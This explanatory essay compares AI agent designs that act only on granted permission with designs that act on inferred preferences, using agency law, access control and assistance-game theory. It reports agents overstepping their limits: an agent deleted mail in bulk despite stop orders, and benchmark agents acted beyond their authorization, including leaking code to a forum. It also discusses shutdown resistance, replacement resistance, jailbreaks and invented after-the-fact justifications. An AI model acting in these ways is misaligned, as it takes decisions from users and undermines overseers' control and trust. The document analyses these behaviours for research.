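# Requiring explicit authorization versus inferring preferences in AI design

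## What it means to have permission and what it means to know what someone wants

An AI agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, doing things like sending messages, editing files, placing orders and running code. Today it is usually a large language model with other software around it. Every agent needs a rule for when it may act. In one family of designs, the agent does only what its principal has given it permission to do. In another, it estimates what the principal wants and acts on that estimate. In a hybrid family, it makes the estimate but must ask before acting. All three would behave alike in much everyday work, but they differ when the agent has a good idea of what its principal would like and nobody has told it to go ahead.

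Suppose a user gives an assistant full access to a mailbox and tells it to "suggest what could be deleted". The assistant can delete messages and is probably right about which ones the user would delete, but the user has not told it to delete anything.

Something close to this happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, had told an agent called OpenClaw to review an inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until told. According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation (replaced earlier text with a shorter summary), and the instruction to wait was lost. The agent began deleting mail in bulk and continued despite three messages ordering it to stop. Yue then ran to the computer, according to a quotation in *The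 world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

Yue's case involves both a lost instruction and a loss of control, and Yue clearly minded the result. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a simpler case. A user named Emily asks for suggestions about her work inbox. The agent returns a list, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily checks and finds that the threads were low-priority and the deleted emails were promotions. Zhang and colleagues hold that the agent did wrong even though it guessed correctly what she wanted.

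### Ability, instruction, preference, authorization

The assistant can delete email because the user gave it access when connecting the account. That access is coarse because the user approves the whole account before the work begins, when nobody yet knows which operations the agent will carry out. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an unsolved part of this problem, which is that an agent may be able to call a mail service's delete function without being authorized to make that particular call for this task and on behalf of this user.

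The *instruction* is the task in the user's own words, and it normally permits more than it mentions. Under American agency law, which governs people who act for others, an agent may do what the words of the principal (the person they act for) designate or imply. The agent may also do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook, an online library of law textbooks, gives the example of someone told to fix a car's brakes. They may pick up a half-inch socket without asking, but they may not open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering brake parts lies in between. In the mailbox example, the instruction to "suggest" deletions covers opening messages and sorting them by sender, but not deleting them, because suggesting a deletion does not require carrying it out.

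A *preference* is what the principal wants or would choose, whether or not they have said so. An *authorization*, or granted permission, is a communicated act by which the principal permits the agent to do something. It may be an instruction, a click on an approval button, or a standing permission, which is a rule the principal sets in advance to allow a class of later actions, forbid them, or require the agent to ask first ("promotions older than a month can go").

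The legal definition of authority contains both ideas. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, in accordance with the principal's "manifestations to the agent", that the principal wishes it to act. The agent's belief must therefore rest on something the principal conveyed. Emily's habit of binning promotions is good evidence of what she wants, but she did not form it to tell her assistant anything.

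A user can therefore want an action they haven't authorized, or authorize one they don't want. Emily wanted the promotions gone but hadn't authorized the agent to remove them. Removing them anyway is overreach, an action outside what the principal authorized, whether or not it causes harm. Zhang and colleagues, who built a test of such behaviour called AuthorizationBench, argue that even harmless overreach matters because it erodes the user's sense of control and the trust that delegation depends on, and because in professional settings the user may have to answer for what the agent did. These reasons are still partly about consequences, though slower ones, and an objector could say that an agent that is right often enough would earn trust by acting.

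The opposite mismatch is an action that the principal authorized but does not want. Suppose a user tells the assistant to delete every email from an online shop, forgetting that one is the receipt for a laptop still under warranty. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from this kind of problem. People are prone to misstate their objectives, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

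The same mismatch arises over time, and under agency law an agent's authority ends once circumstances should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. DeMott (2015), who served as Reporter for the Restatement, writes in *Defining agency and its scope* that the agent must read its instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. An assistant that noticed the laptop receipt could not rely on the wording of the order alone. With outsiders, however, advance consent can bind a principal to later dealings within its scope even if the principal would by then prefer not to be bound. Under these rules, the agent's reading of the principal's wishes can fill in the details of a grant of authority or end it, but cannot substitute for one.

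### Three designs

A permission-only agent takes an action only if the principal has granted permission for it, and otherwise refrains or asks. If it is told to suggest, it reads the mailbox, returns a list and leaves every message where it was. If it is told to delete everything from the shop, it deletes the laptop receipt too, unless it has reason to read the instruction more narrowly. It still has to infer a good deal about what the principal has permitted, such as what "suggest" covers.

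A preference-inferring agent uses the principal's words, behaviour and context to estimate what the principal wants, then acts on that estimate. It treats the request for suggestions as evidence that may well count against deleting, since a user who wanted the messages gone could have said so. A careful agent might therefore hand over the list and stop, as the permission-only agent does. But if its other evidence that the user wants the promotions gone is strong enough, it deletes them. By the same logic, it keeps the laptop receipt despite an explicit order to delete it. It does better than the permission-only agent when the user's words were badly chosen, and worse when its estimate is wrong.

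A gated agent infers what is wanted but must get approval before some or all actions. For example, it picks out forty promotions, asks whether to delete them, and waits. It may need approval for every action or only for those that are hard to undo, such as permanent deletion but not archiving. When it asks, it can look just like a permission-only agent. But it acts on its own estimate when an action doesn't require approval, while a permission-only agent would still need a grant. Both practise deference, which means leaving a decision to the principal when the agent could have made it itself.

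### Four responses

An agent of any design can respond to a possible action in four ways, which *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) distinguishes more carefully than most earlier tests did. It can act, as when the assistant compiles its list. It can ask for permission, for instance to delete the forty promotions. It can ask for a missing fact, such as which of two connected accounts the user meant. Or it can refuse. Pochampally reserves refusal for cases where the obstacle is something other than missing permission or information. A user's request to delete correspondence that a court had ordered preserved would be one such case.

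An agent's requests for information are easy to confuse with its requests for permission. An assistant that needs a fact can get it from any source, for example by searching the mailbox or checking which account the user had open. Permission changes what the agent may do, and only the principal, or someone the principal has appointed, can answer a request for it. The agent may have reason to ask for permission even when it already knows every relevant fact. As Pochampally points out, research on when machines should ask questions has mostly treated asking as a way to get information, and on that view an agent with full information never needs to ask.

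One of Pochampally's experiments shows the practical difference. Whenever an agent ended a simulated task with a question, the experimenter replied with a plain yes and let the agent continue. Agents then took the action after 117 of the 120 questions that asked only for permission. Among the other 107 questions, they acted after 75% of those that mixed permission with a request for information and 65% of those that offered an alternative. They acted after only a third of the questions about timing, as one would expect, since "yes" does not answer "now or on Friday?"

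People do not always sort cases the same way. The three students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios agreed moderately on whether the agent should go ahead (.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less on which of the four responses fitted (.44). Refusal was the majority answer only once, so the scenarios provide little evidence about that response.

For an agent that acts purely on inferred preferences, asking for permission is nearly the same as asking what the user wants. The answer to either "May I delete these?" or "Do you want these gone?" improves the agent's estimate of the user's preferences, and once that estimate is precise enough, the agent has no reason to ask. An agent that acts only with permission still needs the user to say yes, even when it is 99% sure that they would.

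### Two lineages

The permission side comes from access control, the part of computer security that governs which users and programs may use which resources. By the 1970s many people were sharing single machines, and in 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for keeping them out of one another's files. One is the fail-safe default, which denies access unless there is a reason to grant it. A faulty mechanism for granting access tends to shut out someone who should have got in and who soon complains, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone through, perhaps unnoticed. Another principle, least privilege, gives every program only the powers its job requires; by that standard, an assistant told only to make suggestions should never have had the power to delete. (In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, the "principal"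 is the party that receives authorizations, the reverse of its meaning in agency law.) *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and places them against this background. Older systems checked a request against a list, but a user now grants authority to an agent in ordinary sentences whose limits are vague. Five of the 21 systems predict permissions from context instead of having the user specify them, so some permission systems also rely on inference.

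Work on inferring preferences grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and a program learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave early methods for doing this and identified a lasting difficulty, that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A user who leaves newsletters unread may want them gone or may be saving them for a holiday. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) used the approach to learn tasks such as driving from an expert's demonstrations, because the trade-offs a good driver makes are hard to write down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then adapted it to a machine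 that helps someone. A robot that watches a person in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. It should also ask questions and learn from what the person teaches it. Their model is a game, now called an assistance game, in which the human and robot share one reward function that only the human knows.

Nothing in that game corresponds to granting permission. If the human says "go ahead", the robot treats the words as more evidence about the reward. A defender of the approach can answer that the reward function can include people's preference for being asked. Permission then becomes a preference that the agent may weigh against others.

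### Where the designs part

An assistant that infers preferences has reason to consult the user while it is unsure, but it may not have that reason after a year of correct guesses. An assistant that needs explicit authorization may gain from wording its requests so that the user is more likely to agree, while one that serves preferences may gain from making the user easier to please. Both gains are influence incentives, which are benefits an agent gets, by its own objective, from changing a person's preferences, beliefs or answers. The two designs differ in how much of this incentive they create.

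Other disagreements depend on how agents and people perform in practice. How often agents overreach when only an instruction's wording restrains them matters as much as how carefully a user reads the fortieth approval request of the day. Users pay less attention as requests accumulate, a problem called approval fatigue. They also stop responding, fall ill and die while mail keeps arriving. The example of Emily's promotions also leaves open whether the assistant would still owe it to her to ask if it could always predict her answer correctly.

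## The case for acting only on granted permission

Someone can believe that agents guess well and still think Emily's assistant was wrong to act on its guess, even though the guess was right. On this view, even a very good guess about what a person wants doesn't give an agent permission to act, just as a neighbour who knows you would lend your car still has to ask for it.

### The rule

Under a permission rule, an agent may take an action it is technically able to take only if its principal has granted permission. The principal can add or withdraw permissions, and silence leaves them unchanged. An agent that infers preferences instead acts once it estimates a high enough probability, given the stakes, that the principal wants the action. Under the permission rule, that estimate has no bearing on whether the agent may act.

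The rule doesn't determine which action in *G* the agent should take. An assistant with permission to read and list messages must still choose which ones to list, and it may use everything it knows about Emily to choose well. A permission-only agent can therefore have a detailed model of its principal, as long as it uses the model only to choose among granted actions, never to add to them. *G* must always include doing nothing and asking for permission, or an agent without a grant could never request one.

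*Default Authorisation*, a set of teaching notes from Imperial College London, calls acting only on granted permission a "default negative" policy. A "default positive" policy permits anything not explicitly forbidden. If people could list every possible action in advance, either policy could give the same results. The policies differ on actions nobody thought of, and an agent that can write and run code will keep finding those. The notes generally recommend the negative default, particularly on networks, and accept the positive one in closed, trusted settings such as home computers. A home computer is no longer a closed, trusted setting if its agent reads email from strangers.

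### From shared computers to agents

Saltzer and Schroeder credit the fail-safe default to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. In the section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they argue that designers should have to justify giving access, not refusing it, because a large system will contain some objects that nobody has considered properly. In Emily's mailbox, this might be a folder of tax records that she forgot about when she connected the account. She could lose the folder if the system allows access by default, whereas a system that refuses access by default would have to ask her permission first.

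Least privilege means keeping *G* small, which limits the damage from an accident. It also means that fewer programs could have misused any given power, so an investigator has fewer to examine. Saltzer and Schroeder add the principle of complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. They distrusted systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. In Summer Yue's case, the software lost the order to wait, and no such check was in place to enforce it.

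Their definitions are less helpful to the permission view. They call the release or modification of information unauthorized when it happens "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information". By that standard Emily's assistant did nothing unauthorized, because she wanted the promotions gone. Access lists protected people's wishes on machines that could not infer them. Someone who favours inference could agree and reply that machines now can. Defenders of the permission view therefore need reasons that apply even when the agent guesses correctly.

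### Why harmless overreach can be a wrong

One such reason comes from moral philosophy. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes a morality of humanity, which is concerned with promoting others' welfare, from a morality of respect, which limits what we may do to people because they have the authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. Emily's assistant did her no harm and perhaps a small favour, so her complaint has to be that it failed to respect her by making a decision that was hers. This is close to the usual explanation of why consent matters, which, according to Healey (2022) in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, appeals to the autonomy of the person who can give or withhold it.

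The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch starts from boundaries. His *«Boundaries», Part 3a* gives examples including a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border. Critch defines a boundary as a directed Markov blanket, which is roughly a set of variables that carries all influence between an inside and an outside, with one part for incoming influence (perception) and another for outgoing influence (action). Influence that gets in any other way breaches the boundary. An observer could in principle detect the breach by measuring the flow of information, without knowing what anyone wants. Critch therefore aims to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* quotes him on this with approval. An agent could then respect a person without a model of that person's utility function, the numerical score of how much they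 want each outcome.

A person opens a boundary for a particular purpose by consenting. In Critch's example, a householder lets in an electrician to do repairs. The electrician may not sneak in at another time to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the researcher known as davidad describes a patient who agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour. A machine that always protected people's skin would stop the operation. To avoid this, the theory needs "boundary protocols", which are rules for opening a boundary by agreement. Davidad did not yet see how to work out their mathematical details.

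A body has a boundary even before anyone makes a rule about it, but Emily's messages sit on a company's servers, and law, custom and account settings determine which of them she has the right to control. Boundary theory supports the idea that crossing a boundary can be wrong whatever the outcome, but for most of what a digital agent does, it would first need an account of who may permit what to establish where the boundaries are.

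The argument from respect is also weak when little is at stake. Zhang and colleagues count it as overreach when an agent adds an unrequested reaction to its principal's own pull request (a proposed code change). Few people would mind, and asking them first would take more of their time than the reaction did. A defender can insist that the reaction still wrongs them, but convenience could easily outweigh such a small wrong. The argument is much stronger for decisions people care about making themselves, such as what to say to a colleague or how to spend their money.

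### Records and responsibility

Explicit grants also make it easier to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The model's developer, the company that deployed the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

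An investigator can check whether anyone authorized an agent to buy a plane ticket by comparing the record of grants with the record of actions, without assessing the agent's beliefs about the user. If the agent acts on inferred preferences, the investigator has to decide whether its estimate was reasonable, which is harder. As Shavit and colleagues point out, models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, and a model that has to justify an action afterwards is likely to make up a reason.

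Zhang and colleagues use this kind of comparison in their benchmark. For each task they write an "authorization contract" listing the instruction, the completion criteria and the actions the agent is not authorized to take. In one task, the principal wants to know why some code will not compile and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent posts sensitive code in a forum reply and then reports the correct fix. A judge can establish from the contract and the log that the agent completed the task but broke the contract.

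Permissions can also direct a decision to the person who ought to make it. *Basic Principles of Information Protection* gives the example of an airline that does not let its reservation agents print passenger lists, so that a police request for a list has to go to the right level of management. Even if an agent would make the same decision as the manager, the airline has a reason to want the manager to make it.

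However, a record of approval shows only that the user clicked "yes". Shavit and colleagues worry that approval could become a "rubber stamp". A company could use the record to blame a user who had stopped reading the requests because there were so many.

### When the agent's model is wrong

Suppose an assistant picks out 500 messages it thinks Emily would delete, and it is right about 98% of them. If it only gives her the list, she can cross out the ten bad suggestions. If it deletes the messages, she loses ten she wanted and may not know which. The assistant predicts Emily's preferences equally well in both cases, but its mistakes do less damage when it doesn't treat its predictions as permission to act.

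Because the permitted actions *G* are part of the possible actions *A*, the most harmful action in *G* can be no worse than the most harmful action in *A*. A mistaken model can lead a permission-only agent to the worst thing its principal has allowed, and a preference-inferring agent to the worst thing it is able to do. The difference is largest for actions that are harmful and hard to undo. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a large, irreversible financial transaction may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error.

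This protection depends on the agent staying within *G*, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents without access control went outside it in 19.2% of runs. The protection also depends on how much the principal has granted, since permission to do anything in the mailbox rules out very little. The comparison also leaves out the harm from not acting. If a message needs an answer by five o'clock and no grant covers replying, the agent can only ask and wait, which may be the worst option.

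### Keeping the decision with the person

According to DeMott, an agent in law is an extension of the principal (the person the agent acts for). The principal can give the agent new instructions at any point. Some other fiduciaries (people with a legal duty of loyalty to someone else) act as substitutes and must decide what is in that person's best interests. An assistant that set aside its user's instructions for the user's own good would be acting more like a trustee the user had never appointed.

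Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, proposes a similar relationship for far more capable systems in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). Herd uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that has goals, understands its own situation and keeps learning by itself. Much of the discussion of AGI safety concerns giving AGI human values, but Herd thinks it would be easier to make it follow instructions, in a form called "do what I mean and check". Such a system learns what people tend to mean by what they say, without trying to learn what they want.

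Herd compares an AI that acts only on granted permission to a good employee. When first asked to prepare some reports, the employee confirms with the boss which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when they will finish. Even if they are quite sure that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, they will not arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having someone else make that decision.

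For Herd, the main advantage is that nobody has to specify human values correctly before switching the system on. People can ask the system what it intends, correct it or tell it to stop, so they can improve a system that starts out only roughly right. Herd expects this to work only if AI becomes more capable over months or years, which would give people time to notice problems.

The permission rule limits how an agent may pursue its goals, including the goal of following instructions. An agent could take that goal too far. Herd warns that it might take over the world to be sure of carrying out every future command, or kill the person who gave the first command so that nobody could interrupt. No sensible reading of an instruction would put those actions in *G*. Instruction-following therefore seems safer with the permission rule, and the "check" in Herd's formula partly supplies such a rule.

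In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd thought instruction-following was harder than it had first seemed, but also more likely to be what developers would try. One problem is that a system trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from replacing it. Herd suggests a ranked set of standing instructions, with shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second, and the current task third, but admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack". Developers would also have to decide who the principal is and what happens if that person is missing or dead. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's training, could let strangers give it orders. Developers also train the same models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems, and it is hard to predict how these goals would combine in a system that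 remembers its own conclusions about them.

Herd's approach still has the problem that people give foolish and malicious instructions. Better engineering would not solve this, because a design that leaves decisions to people includes those who decide badly. A principal's permission also doesn't protect outsiders, so the design needs other rules as well. Herd would still probably choose instruction-following over value alignment for a first AGI, while objecting that nobody should be building one yet.

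A principal keeps control of a decision only if their "yes" is really their own. *Consent across power differentials* points out that an agent with a lot of control over someone can manipulate, even unintentionally, any sign that it is respecting their wishes.

### When the grant is a sentence

Emily's instruction, "Suggest what could be deleted," names no operation on a mail server. On the most literal reading, *G* would be empty, and the assistant could not even open a message. Emily never wrote *G* down as a list, so the agent has to work it out from her words and their context. A critic can say that this concedes the argument, because the permission-only agent is still acting on an estimate of Emily's mind.

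Human agents face the same difficulty. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which contains the rule on "necessary or incidental" acts, also covers how an agent should interpret the principal's words. An agent who knows that the principal gives a word a particular meaning may rely on that meaning. Otherwise, the agent must read the words as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. The agent's understanding of the principal's objectives must fit both what the principal conveyed and what a reasonable person would infer from the circumstances of the appointment.

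Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of someone hired to drive a package across the country, who may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf but may not sell a house. In another example, Paul sends Adam to buy first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a contract for the books, but the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has added a clause requiring arbitration of any claims about the bullying. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, even though it is in the same document as the purchase. The casebook compares this to a 2018 case in which a court held that a tax and estate-planning attorney lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that was part of a hospital admission form. An AI agent that can click "accept" on a page of terms is in much the same position as Adam.

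Defenders of the permission view can reply that interpreting a grant is a narrower task than estimating what is good for someone, partly because it draws on less evidence. Open Casebook considers someone who buys coffee for a principal because of a magazine article, and concludes that the buyer probably lacks actual authority, since the principal did nothing to convey it. (It leaves open whether appointing an administrative assistant might itself convey that fetching coffee is part of the job.) Other people can also check an interpretation more easily. A stranger could read Emily's sentence and say whether it covers deletion, but would struggle to say whether she is better off without the messages.

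If Emily asks an assistant to "suggest what could be deleted", a reply with suggestions works well. Opening her messages may mark some of them as read, but that change is incidental to the job. Archiving them would go beyond the request, even though it is easy to undo. This remains true even if the assistant learns that Emily has deleted every promotion she received for five years.

"Clean up my inbox" is harder to interpret because it describes a result and leaves the method open. If Emily has used the phrase before and complained when the assistant deleted things, it knows what she means. If she hasn't, her habit of deleting promotions becomes evidence of what she means, and the assistant is reasoning much as a preference-inferring agent would. It can still ask her if it is unsure.

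Now suppose she says "handle my email the way I would". She has permitted almost any action in her mailbox and made her own preferences the standard, so the assistant cannot follow the instruction without estimating them. The assistant's authority still comes from her, covers only her email and ends when she says so, but otherwise the assistant differs little from an agent that infers preferences. The reply to the critic is therefore strong for narrow instructions and weakens as they become broader.

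Agency law limits what a broad grant of permission can cover. DeMott explains that when an act would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty, the principal must consent to that specific act, or to a type of act they could reasonably expect. The agent must also deal fairly and disclose the material facts. If an AI assistant were under the same duty, "handle my email" would not allow it to steer Emily towards a shop that pays it a commission. A designer could likewise accept general grants for ordinary work and require specific ones where the principal is most at risk.

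Emily could avoid much of this interpretation by stating her limits precisely, but that takes effort and can lead to mistakes. In *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, Saltzer and Schroeder warn that users make errors when they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different specification language. Michael and Roesner found a related trade-off among the 21 permission systems they surveyed. Twelve reduce the work of specifying a policy, for example by accepting ordinary sentences or predicting what the user would allow. Five of those twelve emphasise deterministic enforcement, which applies a policy the same way every time, and two express policies in a formal language, but none does both.

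## The case for acting on inferred preferences

People who struggle to state their limits precisely also struggle to state their goals. In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) argues that this undermines the "standard model" of building AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. The model works for a game like Go, where the rules define winning. In most of life, Russell sees very little chance that anyone could specify an objective completely and correctly, and a more capable machine will pursue a mistaken one more effectively.

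Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designer could forbid dumping, but would then have to anticipate the next way the robot could exploit the reward.

Russell would instead give the machine one aim, to satisfy people's preferences, and leave it uncertain about what those preferences are. The machine would learn about them from what people do, including the orders they give. An order to delete every email from a shop is therefore strong evidence that the user wants most of those emails deleted, but much weaker evidence that they want to delete a laptop receipt they have forgotten about.

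### Orders as evidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out what a machine could gain by treating orders as evidence of a person's preferences. In their model, a person gives a robot an order in each round and the robot decides what to do. Every possible action has features (for an email, perhaps its sender and age), and the person's hidden preferences give each feature a weight. The person tends to order good actions but makes mistakes. The probability of ordering an action is proportional to exp(*Q*/*β*), where *Q* is the action's value to the person and *β* measures how error-prone they are. The robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action according to that estimate.

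Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that acts on preferences inferred from a person's orders, if its model of the person is right, does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and does better if the person ever makes a mistake. Any single order might be a mistake, but a long run of orders shows what the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot obeyed less as it learned more, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. Its advantage over an obedient robot was eventually largest with the most error-prone people, but took longer to reach that level because their orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

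A robot can do better than its orders only by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should yield to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. They still advise designers to err on the side of obedience for now, because any real robot's model of a person will contain errors.

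Their proof is weaker evidence against permission-only agents than it might seem, because it compares the inferring robot with one that must carry out every order and cannot reply. A permission-only agent can wait and ask, "Including the laptop receipt?", which secures some of the same benefit. Unlike the robot in the model, though, it is not allowed to replace the order with an action it considers better.

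### The assistance game in full

People reveal what they want not only by giving orders but also by working, correcting mistakes and showing others how to do things. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, now usually called an assistance game, covers all of these. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define it with eight elements, illustrated here with Emily's mailbox.

| Element | Meaning | In the mailbox |
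|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | Which messages exist and where they are |
| *A*ᴴ | The human's possible actions | Opening, deleting, writing to the assistant |
| *A*ᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Listing, archiving, deleting, asking |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A deleted message goes to the bin |
| *Θ* | The possible preferences; only the human knows the true one, *θ* | How much Emily values each kind of message |
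| *R* | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given *θ* | Points for removing junk, minus points for losing something she needs |
| *P*₀ | The probabilities of starting states and preferences, known to both players | What people like Emily tend to want |
| *γ* | A number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count | How much next month's inbox matters today |

A starting state and a value of *θ* are drawn at random when the game begins, and only Emily sees *θ*. At each step, both players observe the state and choose an action, then receive the same reward and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that gives the highest expected total discounted reward.

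Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. But making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. It works better for the person to explain the steps and show the robot where the spare coffee is, and for the robot to ask what the button with the steam symbol does. In an assistance game, the person and the robot share a reward, which gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so nobody has to program either as a separate goal.

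In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. Seeing this, a robot that started with no idea of their tastes would conclude that they probably much prefer staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot can infer that they hardly care which they get, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

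Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the players can always reach the best result even if the robot bases its choices only on the state of the world and its current beliefs about *θ*. This makes the problem much easier to solve than most games in which two players know different things, though it can still be very hard. The best result here is what two players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly in advance, which people and their software have not done.

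### Why an uncertain agent waits

A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve anything once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed that uncertainty about the objective can reverse this. Their game concerns a single action, which is worth some amount *U* to the human. The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot has three choices:

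- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a result worth *U*.
- It can announce what it would like to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, for 0.

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same game models any situation in which an agent can defer a decision to a human. For an agent managing a mailbox, the action might be deleting a message, and being switched off would mean leaving the message alone.

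A rational human lets the robot act when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot *U* or 0, whichever is larger, and its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. If the robot decides alone, it has to choose before it learns *U*. The best it can do is the larger of E[*U*], from acting, and 0, from switching itself off. The gain from waiting is the difference:

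E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The gain can never be negative, because max(*U*, 0) is always at least as large as both *U* and 0, so its average is at least as large as both 0 and the average of *U*. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose deleting a message is worth +10 to Emily with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the assistant deletes it without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, Emily approves the deletion only if it benefits her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Asking adds 4 because it avoids a 40% chance of losing 10.

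If the probabilities are swapped, the deletion is probably a mistake, with only a 40% chance that Emily would welcome it. Acting is then worth −2, so an assistant that had to decide alone would leave the message where it was, which is worth 0. Asking is worth 4, again a gain of 4 over deciding alone, because the assistant can still delete the message if Emily wants it to. The same reasoning that restrains an agent inclined to act also gives a cautious agent a reason to ask instead of doing nothing.

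Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, meaning how much better someone can expect to choose if they learn something first. An answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. It must also have something to do with what the person wants. If Emily answered by tossing a coin, asking would be worth half of 2, and the assistant would do better to delete the message straight away. (People who answer carelessly fall somewhere in between.)

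The gain from asking also shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the deletion is worth +10, acting is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so asking is still better, but only by 0.1.

### When a question costs more than it is worth

The off-switch game leaves out the time and effort a human spends answering the robot. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, include them. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut itself off every time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. A robot that takes into account the time its owner spends answering will sometimes act without asking.

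In the mailbox example, suppose asking Emily a question reduces the value to her by *c*. Asking is then worth 6 − *c*, and deleting without asking is still worth 2, so the assistant asks if *c* is below 4 and otherwise deletes without asking.

Now let *p* be the probability that the deletion is worth +10, and suppose asking a question is worth −1. When deleting looks better than leaving the message alone, asking gains 10 × (1 − *p*), so the assistant asks only if *p* is below 0.9. When leaving it alone looks better, asking gains 10 × *p*, so the assistant asks only if *p* is above 0.1. It therefore asks when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.9, deletes the message when *p* is higher, and leaves it alone when *p* is lower. As the assistant learns Emily's habits, fewer messages fall in the middle range, so it asks less.

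An agent that is inclined to act stops asking once the probability of a mistake, multiplied by the harm it would do, falls below the inconvenience of the question. If losing a folder of tax records would be 1,000 times as bad for Emily as being asked about it, the assistant has to be more than 99.9% sure that she wants the folder deleted before deleting it without asking.

The rule also affects how an agent asks. When an assistant has picked out 500 messages for deletion with 98% accuracy, asking about any one of them gains 0.2 on average, less than the 1 that Emily loses by answering. But if the assistant shows her the whole list, she can rescue the ten messages picked by mistake, worth 10 each, for a gain of 100. An assistant that follows the rule should therefore show her the list if she would lose less than 100 by reading it. A permission-only agent would also show her the list, but because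 it needs her approval.

The two designs still differ on Emily's promotional emails, which an inferring assistant deletes if it is confident enough that they are junk. But its calculation can also include her wish to be consulted. If *d* is the harm to Emily of having the decision made for her, the assistant should ask whenever the expected harm of a mistake plus *d* exceeds *c*, the burden of asking. If *d* is 2 and *c* is 1, it would ask every time, even when certain of the answer.

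However, the agent also has to estimate *d*. If it underestimates how much Emily minds, nothing else in the design requires it to ask her. Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call an agent that sometimes acts first "corrigible", the usual term for a system that cooperates with people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. But they suspect that such an agent may be the more desirable kind.

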